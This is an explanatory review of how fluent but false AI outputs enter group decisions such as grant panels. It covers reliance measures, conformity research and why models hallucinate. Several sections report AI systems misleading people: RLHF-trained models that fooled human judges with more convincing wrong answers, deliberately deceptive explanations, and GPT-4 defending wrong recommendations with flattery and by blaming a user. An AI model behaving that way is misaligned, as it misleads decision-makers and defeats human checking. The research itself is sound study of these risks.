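# Persuasive but wrong AI outputs in group decisions

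## What a persuasive AI error is and how it enters a group decision

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by continuing patterns learned from very large amounts of existing writing. Much of this text is accurate, but some is false and reads just like the rest. People increasingly use it in group decisions, such as those made by hiring panels, clinical teams, boards and committees. Researchers have begun to ask whether a group is better or worse than a lone reader at keeping false claims out of a decision. Their work draws on two older fields, the study of how people use automated advice and the social psychology of groups.

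In an invented case, Ruth, Omar and Lena sit on the grant panel of a small charity, which can pay for either a reading scheme or a breakfast club in local schools. Before the meeting, an AI system writes them a two-page briefing. It cites a randomised trial of the reading scheme with 1,200 pupils, gives the authors, journal and year, and reports a benefit of four months' extra progress. The trial does not exist, but the panel funds the reading scheme, and all three members give the trial as their main reason.

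The sentence about the trial is a persuasive error, meaning a wrong AI output whose wording, reasoning or apparent sources make it seem right to the reader. It is also a hallucination, the usual name for false or invented content that a generative model presents as fact. Invented citations like this one have reached real reports and court filings. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as especially troublesome because they often look highly plausible and are internally consistent. Some persuasive errors are not hallucinations. The briefing could have cited a real trial and argued smoothly from it to a conclusion that the data do not support. Whether an error is persuasive also depends on the reader. A literacy researcher who knows every large trial in the field would have doubted the sentence, so it would not have been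 a persuasive error for them.

A persuasive error, unlike a deliberate lie, does not require anyone to intend to deceive. If the applicants had made up the trial, the panel could have asked who stood to gain from it, but looking for a motive behind a persuasive error may turn up nothing. An obvious mistake is easier to tell apart from a persuasive error because readers notice it. If the briefing had put the cost of a scheme in six schools at £40 million, all three members would have corrected it. A biased but accurate summary is harder to distinguish. Suppose a briefing describes two real trials with good results and leaves out three real trials that found nothing. The panel is still misled, even though every sentence matches its source. Checking the sources would expose an invented trial, but somebody would have to know about the missing trials to catch the bias.

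### Four routes into the meeting

In the simplest arrangement, everyone in the group sees the AI's advice. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave groups of three the profile of a criminal defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Each group talked in a chatroom until it agreed on its own prediction. In the chat logs, members used the COMPAS prediction as a reference point for their opening opinions and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. If Ruth, Omar and Lena all read the briefing the night before, they start the discussion with the trial as common ground.

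The AI may instead brief one member in private. Suppose that only Ruth reads the document, and she tells the others that a solid trial supports the reading scheme. Because Omar and Lena hear this from a colleague, they don't apply whatever caution they keep for machine-written text, and they cannot check the wording themselves. However, they have formed their views without the AI and may know something that contradicts it.

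An AI can also take part in the discussion as a member. Zercher and colleagues added a ChatGPT-based teammate to some of the 81 teams in their experiment. One version had all the information relevant to the decision, and another had only part of it, as the human members did. People can question an AI member, which they can't do with a document, and this helps if the questions expose a gap. But if Omar asks how the fictitious trial measured reading, the AI may give a fluent answer that is also made up.

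In the last arrangement, the AI is a facilitator, which manages the conversation but doesn't argue for any option. In the experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, posted a message to a group of five every 90 seconds. The researchers told it to make sure everyone spoke and to keep a running tally of pros and cons, but gave it no facts about the options. A facilitator with such a limited role has fewer opportunities to invent a trial, but its summaries could still do harm. For example, if Lena mentions a study she only half remembers, the AI might list "strong trial evidence" in its tally as a pro of the reading scheme.

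Real products combine these arrangements. For example, one assistant in a firm's meeting software may brief everyone beforehand, answer questions during the call and write the minutes afterwards.

### Counting how often people follow

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, while reliance concerns whether people act on the advice, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) puts it. People can rely on advice without trusting its source. In an example from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a client may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that the advice is the best on offer. The discussion below is about reliance.

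Chiang and colleagues define three fractions, and many other studies use something close to them:

- Reliance is the number of final decisions that match the AI, divided by all decisions.
- Over-reliance is the number of final decisions that match a wrong AI, divided by all decisions on which the AI was wrong.
- Under-reliance is the number of final decisions that differ from a correct AI, divided by all decisions on which the AI was correct.

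Suppose Omar marks thirty factual claims in old grant applications true or false, with an AI verdict beside each one. The AI is right on twenty claims and wrong on ten. Omar's final answer matches the AI's on sixteen of the claims it got right and six of those it got wrong. His reliance is 22/30, or 73%. His over-reliance is 6/10, or 60%, and his under-reliance is 4/20, or 20%. We can learn very little from the 73% alone, because it counts matches with right and wrong verdicts together.

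Over-reliance doesn't show whether the AI caused a person's mistakes. Omar agreed with a wrong AI six times, but he might have made the same six mistakes without it. Schemmer and colleagues consider this distinction important ethically as well as statistically, because a person who gave up the right answer because of the AI is in a different position from one who never had it. They borrow a method from older research on human advisers, in which people answer, see the advice, and then answer again. This makes it possible to count harmful switching, in which a person gives up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. The denominator is now the cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

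Let Lena work through the same thirty claims, and look only at the ten on which the AI was wrong.

| | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 4 | 10 |
| Right first answers given up for the AI's | 0 | 4 |
| Final answers that match the wrong AI | 6 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Harmful switching | 0/4 = 0% | 4/10 = 40% |

Omar looks more gullible than Lena when measured by over-reliance. Harmful switching reverses the ranking, because Lena abandoned four right answers after seeing the AI's and Omar abandoned none. The arithmetic is correct in both rows. The rankings differ because Omar knows less about the subject and happens to make the same errors as the AI, while Lena knows the subject well but defers to the AI.

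Wrong advice can do damage without changing anybody's answer. Over-reliance counts these cases but harmful switching does not, so harmful switching isn't simply the better measure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists, adopts the term "false confirmation" for when an erroneous AI reinforces a judgement that was already flawed. Earlier research, cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that people may look less hard at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If the AI had not agreed with Omar, he might have caught some of his six errors on a second look or raised them as doubts in a meeting.

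Researchers have not settled on one way to count over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted every match with a wrong AI as over-reliance, ten left out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and two sorted all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer into separate categories. The term "automation bias" also has several meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for a general tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, uses it as a code for following incorrect advice, and medical studies often reserve it for harmful switching.

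Rates of harmful switching also depend on which cases are in the denominator. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation kept a correct first answer against wrong advice about 72% of the time, which puts harmful switching near 28%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. They report a rate of 7%, a quarter of the hotel-review figure, but this is 38 reversals out of all 560 assessments, including the many where the AI was right or the expert's first answer was wrong. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

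Both figures also reflect more than persuasion. Without AI help, the hotel-review participants scored around 55% on a two-way choice, so many of their correct first answers must have been lucky guesses that they had little reason to defend. And an expert who looks at the same slide twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give two different answers even without AI.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It defines reliance as the probability that the final decision follows the AI when the AI and the person's own prediction differ, and compares this with what a perfectly rational decision-maker would do with the same information. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than that decision-maker would. Suppose that the AI is right nine times in ten, that Omar alone does worse, and that nothing on the page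 helps him tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. His best policy is to follow the AI every time, but under the usual fraction that policy scores 100% on over-reliance. Persuasive errors are close to this situation by definition, so a high score need not mean that the reader was careless.

### What the measures need from a group

Harmful switching can be measured only if people answer once before they see the AI's advice. Participants did so in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Chiang and colleagues instead showed the COMPAS prediction alongside each profile from the start, as a real panel's briefing pack would. With this design, researchers can measure over-reliance but not harmful switching, because if a group sided with a wrong prediction, they cannot tell from the final decision alone how its members would have voted without it.

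Advice that comes first also brings in anchoring, the pull of the first answer seen on later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, after finding that even an irrelevant number drew people's estimates towards it. For decisions on a scale, researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio known as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

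If Lena scores an application at 40, the AI suggests 80 and she settles on 60, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues, using a related statistical model, found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the pathologists' own earlier one, and for more when time was short. As they note, moving halfway is roughly what a rational person would do with honest and independent advice. It becomes harmful when the advice is badly wrong but shows no sign of being wrong.

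Two further gaps matter for committees. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most reliance experiments used AI that gives a single label, such as "will reoffend", which a person can only accept or reject. A two-page briefing contains dozens of claims, and a panel may reject its recommendation but still believe the invented trial. A group also has no single first answer. If Ruth and Omar privately preferred the breakfast club and Lena the reading scheme, researchers can treat the early majority as the group's starting point or count each member separately, and the two methods can give different rates.

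### Older findings about groups

Psychologists had studied wrong answers in groups for decades before any of those answers came from a machine. Asch (1955) described the best-known experiment in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Groups of seven to nine male students said in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but the 123 real subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers on those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did.

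Variations on the experiment are directly relevant to small panels. One opponent had almost no effect (3.6% errors), two produced 13.6% errors and three 31.8%, and extra opponents added little after that. A single partner who gave the right answer cut the subject's errors to a quarter of their level against a unanimous majority. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced errors to 9%. But unlike the subjects, who could easily see the lines they were judging, nobody on the grant panel can see that there was no trial.

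In Asch's interviews, some subjects said they had yielded because they decided they must be wrong, while others thought the majority was mistaken but went along anyway. Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, also from 1955, called these two processes informational influence, which is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, and normative influence, which is conforming to what others expect. To isolate normative influence, they hid the participants from one another and told some of them that they formed a team, with theatre tickets for the teams that made the fewest errors. Although the tickets rewarded accuracy, team members made an average of 12.47 socially influenced errors out of a possible 24, about twice the 5.92 made by people under the same conditions with no team.

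The same study includes a simple countermeasure. When participants sat face to face and, before hearing the others, wrote their own judgement on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect, their errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67. The samples were small, about a dozen people per condition, but the drop is large.

A persuasive AI error can involve both kinds of influence. The briefing looks like evidence to each member. Once Ruth and Omar have endorsed it aloud, Lena would also have to contradict two colleagues to disagree with it.

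Members can fail even when nobody feels any pressure, because the facts that would settle the matter are scattered among them. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this kind of task, called a hidden profile, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. The best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each holds alone. They argued that discussion tends to focus on facts that everyone already has and on facts that favour the options members already prefer. In a numerical version by Alsobay and colleagues, groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each favourable fact about a city counted as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1. Across all the facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but the researchers distributed the facts so that every member's own sheet gave Myloria 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. The members could therefore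 compare preferences, agree unanimously on Myloria and be wrong. The AI facilitator got groups to share more of the facts, but their final choices did not change significantly.

An AI error that everyone has read has an advantage in such a discussion because it is already shared information. Suppose only Ruth knows that the trial's supposed lead author is a marine biologist. The trial will come up repeatedly because all three can mention it, but the author's field will come up only if Ruth thinks it worth mentioning. Whether that fact then changes minds depends partly on demonstrability, meaning how easily she can prove her point to the other two.

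Groupthink, the best-known idea in this area, probably has the weakest support. According to this theory, developed by the psychologist Irving Janis, a cohesive group can want agreement so much that it stops examining its options. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, lists a strong shared identity, a directive leader and a crisis among the conditions that favour it. Janis worked largely from case histories of American foreign-policy failures, and laboratory tests have supported only parts of the theory. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller have criticised it as too deterministic and too narrow an account of how groups solve problems. It also fits the grant panel less well than it first appears to, because it describes members who have doubts and keep them quiet. Three people who have each read a convincing account of the same fictitious trial may have no doubts to suppress,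 though their quick agreement would look much the same from outside.

Researchers who have given AI advice to groups disagree about how groups respond to it. Some find that groups follow wrong AI advice more than individuals do, because members treat the advice as common ground and take one another's agreement as confirmation. Others find that discussion filters out errors, because only one member needs to notice an error and explain it to the rest. Still others think the result depends on which members hold which facts and on whether the AI advises, takes part or runs the meeting.

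## Why a fluent AI error is hard to recognise

A persuasive error gets into a group's discussion because somebody read it and noticed nothing wrong. Careless reading explains some of this. Much of the rest comes from training, which makes a language model's prose reliably good but does less to make its claims accurate.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text from the words before it. It can then write by repeatedly adding a likely next word to the text. Nothing in this process checks whether the resulting sentence is true. In post-training, developers use example answers, human ratings and automatic scoring to turn the model into an assistant.

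Suppose the model has just written "a randomised trial by" in the charity's briefing. In its training text, a surname, a year and a journal usually follow those words, so the model produces all three. The most likely name is probably the right one if many documents discuss the trial, but even if none do, some name will still be the most likely, and it will look like an education researcher's name.

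Falsehoods in the training text cause some errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a well-trained predictor would make errors even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof links writing to a task that seems easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. With V for the number of valid statements, the result is:

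rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

The factor of 2 comes from what each kind of test mistake implies about the model's writing. If the model accepts a falsehood, it must write that falsehood with a probability above 1/E. The falsehood appears in the test with half that probability, 1/(2E), so the mistake counts at least twice as much in writing as in the test. If the model rejects a truth, it gives that truth too little probability. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other statements it rejects, and when falsehoods far outnumber truths, most of it goes to falsehoods.

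For example, suppose a model has to name the birthday of a person whose date of birth appears nowhere in its training text. It gives each day an equal probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date in the test, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives a false-output rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also the chance that a single guess among 365 dates is wrong.

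Models do nearly as badly on facts that the training text mentions only once. Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because thousands of documents repeat it. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how many the sample had missed.

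Academic references have been a prominent source of hallucinations, although by this rule models should be good at them, because publications turn up repeatedly in CVs, web pages and other papers' reference lists. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. The charity's model could therefore have invented a trial even if its training text had described the real ones many times.

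### Scoring that rewards a guess

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training has reduced hallucinations and could move models some way towards that behaviour, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models works against further progress.

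Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave a little. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

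The *Nature* paper also reports a test of a simple safeguard on four then-frontier models. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it declined. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its score when a wrong answer loses a point. The shares of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from those two numbers.

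| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| with safeguard | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| with safeguard | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| with safeguard | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| with safeguard | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard removed at least a third of each model's errors, and about two-thirds for three of the four. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out.

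Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, a right answer gains one and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but at penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than declining every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Ruth would have to think of adding one to her request for a briefing and choose a sensible number.

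### Training on approval

Training on human ratings can also reward convincing errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Raters approve answers that look right to them, so when they can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

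Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect when nobody intends it. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. The answers went to 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes per item. The programs went to ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code.

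RLHF raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The judges also became worse at catching errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, they accepted 41% of its answers before and 65% after. Their overall error rate in this comparison reached 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. With a different reward, based on the general preferences of chatbot users, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. The judges made no less effort after RLHF. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer than before.

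The judges' comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes switched from defending option A to defending option B, or included invented, irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and one judge gave statistics the model had invented as the reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, which pushed the students towards testing them by running them rather than reading the code. Many of these programs passed every test the students wrote.

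These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, small by current standards, and the judges worked under time pressure, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less. Developers now widely use such rewards for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. There is no answer key for which school scheme a charity should fund, so training for that kind of advice still has to rely on someone's opinion of what a good answer looks like.

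### What the reader can no longer see

People who are unsure of a fact often show it. If Lena half remembers a study, she may pause, say she thinks it was somewhere in Yorkshire, or leave out the number of pupils. Omar and Ruth can use these signs to decide how much to rely on what she says. The signs are imperfect, since some people are confidently wrong and some experts sound hesitant, but a person who writes a precise, well-organised account of a trial has usually read about it.

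The classification argument explains why this link is much weaker with a language model. A model can learn spelling, grammar and citation layout almost perfectly because they follow regular patterns, but one-off facts follow no such pattern. The model's prose therefore stays equally good when it lacks the facts.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A person bluffing in an exam might have written "sometime in autumn" and been right. The model's dates were exact but wrong, and each looked just like a correct answer. When they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and year, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three replies would know there was a problem, but a reader normally asks only once.

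When a model succeeds at an easy task, that is also weaker evidence that it will succeed again than it would be for a colleague. A colleague who correctly counts the mugs in a photograph can be trusted to do it again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested whether the same is true of models, using 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated runs and on all the variants in a group. Given four chances, the same models solved every group at least once, so their failures were lapses on tasks they could do.

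The gap is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, a skill that matters little for a written briefing. But the same arithmetic applies to a briefing. If it makes forty factual claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all forty are right is about 45%.

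Models have also become more likely to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this Google model, unreleased at the time, had the lowest hallucination rate in November 2026 among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 4.2% appears to be how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. By the same measure, Gemini 3 Pro's results in the table above give a rate of more than 90%, though on different questions.

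### Whether rarer errors get less scrutiny

Better models should put fewer errors in briefings, but the number that reach the decision also depends on how much readers check. If one claim in five is false, Omar finds an error in every five claims he looks up, on average, and the work feels worthwhile, but at one in fifty he may check all afternoon and find no errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and Omar responds by checking 20% of the claims instead of 80%. The share of claims that are both false and unchecked falls only from 2% to 1.6%, even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors.

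Those numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence on AI text. The closest parallel comes from studies of visual search. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people looking for a target object in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport screeners and radiologists also look for things that are rarely there. Reading differs from visual search because a reader can look straight at a false sentence and still not recognise that it is false. But in both tasks, people who seldom find anything have reason to stop looking sooner. Most readers also never learn which of the answers they accepted were wrong, so repeated use does little to correct the habit.

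Court records are consistent with this account but don't confirm it. According to Voss, a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier, while models improved a great deal. In one case, the court ordered more than $110,000 in sanctions over 15 non-existent cases and eight made-up quotations. Lawyers may have checked less carefully as the tools got better, but the rise may also reflect more lawyers using AI, or more judges and opponents looking for invented cases.

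### When the model gives its reasons

If the wording of an answer doesn't reveal whether it is right, asking the model to explain its reasoning may not help either. Researchers have tested such explanations in several settings and found that they often made wrong answers more convincing.

Danry and colleagues (2025) ran a pre-registered online experiment with true and false news headlines. Participants rated how much they believed each headline and could revise the rating after an AI system labelled it true or false, with or without an explanation. Some systems were honest, while others gave the wrong label and, when they explained it, used a deceptive argument. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did, and they raised belief in false headlines more than the wrong label alone did. A tendency to reflect before answering, measured by a standard test,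 did not reliably protect participants. Explanations were less persuasive when their reasons did not logically support the label.

The researchers had the system write those deceptive arguments on purpose. A reader who sees only the text can't tell them from hallucinations, so the result probably also applies to persuasive errors. But it doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant produces arguments of that quality.

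*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that comes closer to the work of a grant panel. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues found that the rationales increased reliance on the AI and did not strengthen the evaluators' own judgement. They connect this with the mental load of screening many proposals quickly. They also found signs that the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

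APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* carries a ComputerWorld summary of what appears to be the same study. According to that summary, evaluators deferred to incorrect AI decisions more often when the AI explained them, and did better when it gave no reasons. The AI's decisions were judged against those of independent human experts, because nobody knows yet which of the 48 innovations will succeed. The experts can be wrong too, so an evaluator who sided with the AI against them may occasionally have been right. Every such decision may therefore not have been an error, but that doesn't explain why adding a rationale to the same recommendation would make people follow it more.

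Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked for features of an AI answer that help people tell whether it is correct. In a pre-registered experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI system. The researchers varied whether the system's answer was correct, included an explanation and linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources and visible contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers.

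These experiments suggest that readers do check an argument for flaws and give it less weight when they find one. An explanation therefore protects them from a model's mistake only if the mistake produces a flaw they can see in the explanation. This makes the findings of Wen and colleagues more troubling, because the contradictions that helped Kim's participants are the kind of flaw that became rarer in wrong answers after RLHF.

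Sources are more promising because readers can use them to check a claim outside the text. This helps only if the cited source exists. If a panel never looks up the trial cited in the charity's briefing, the citation works like one more line of explanation and makes the claim look better supported.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

A sceptical reader can also question the model. Omar might ask how the trial measured reading, or whether the model is sure of the sample size. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of management consultants by Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues, suggests that such questions can lead the model to make a stronger case for the same conclusion. Walsh describes the study for the MIT Sloan School of Management in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*.

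The researchers followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other support for it. If the consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the questioning continued, the model used a wider mix of tactics, including claims to credibility, restated logic and a friendlier tone. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data.

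Having a person question an AI's output is a weaker safeguard than organisations assume, according to the study of consultants using GPT-4. Lifshitz, a co-author, calls the whole approach "compromised". The evidence supports a narrower claim. Many of the consultants' prompts asked for clarification or justification, so GPT-4 was doing what they requested when it gave more reasons, and holding firm is right when the answer is correct. But GPT-4 defended wrong recommendations in the same way, so the consultants could learn little from how hard it argued. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones may concede more readily, but the responses of a model that gives way whenever someone objects would be equally uninformative.

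Pretraining helps explain why questioning goes wrong in this way. Once the invented trial is in the conversation, it is part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next, and the most likely reply to a question about how a trial measured reading is the name of a reading test. To find out that the trial doesn't exist, Omar would have to look for it outside the chat, which is also what the study advises.

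## How often individuals follow wrong AI answers, and what makes them stop

People who ask an AI system for an answer usually accept it, even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured this with seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. In the first experiment, 359 people attempted the puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone. The rest could open a chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short rationale.

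Participants opened the chat on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the chat available, people got 71.0% right when the AI was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

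The 79.8% over-reliance rate includes people who would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. But anyone who followed a wrong answer got the puzzle wrong, so people who opened the chat on these puzzles were right at most about 20% of the time, compared with 46% for people working alone. Unless they mostly opened it for puzzles they were going to fail, the AI led them to miss many puzzles they would otherwise have solved. People who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit).

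### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments that tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants could answer or decline each of six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

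"I don't know" and similar responses fell most in the second experiment, from 44% without AI to 3% with it. In the other four experiments, they fell from 36% to 6%, 17% to 1%, 32% to 2% and 35% to 1% when no money was at stake. In the last of these, the AI's answer appeared beside each question automatically, so the effect doesn't depend on people seeking advice. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the only experiment that measured it. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake.

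That fall in accuracy doesn't show how often ordinary assistants mislead people, because the researchers chose both the questions and the model to produce errors. When they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know which answers were right, and someone whose AI system usually gets film trivia right has a fair reason to believe it about a turtle's colour. The loss of correct answers is harder to excuse, because some participants must have abandoned answers they knew, or never tried to remember them once the AI had given one.

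### What people learn from a track record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people become more careful with an AI that keeps making mistakes. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

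In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to say false things. It built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how often participants gave in.

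In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question on which the student had little confidence. Advisers that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, compared with 80% for those that had been right half the time and 61% for those that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers. The rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference.

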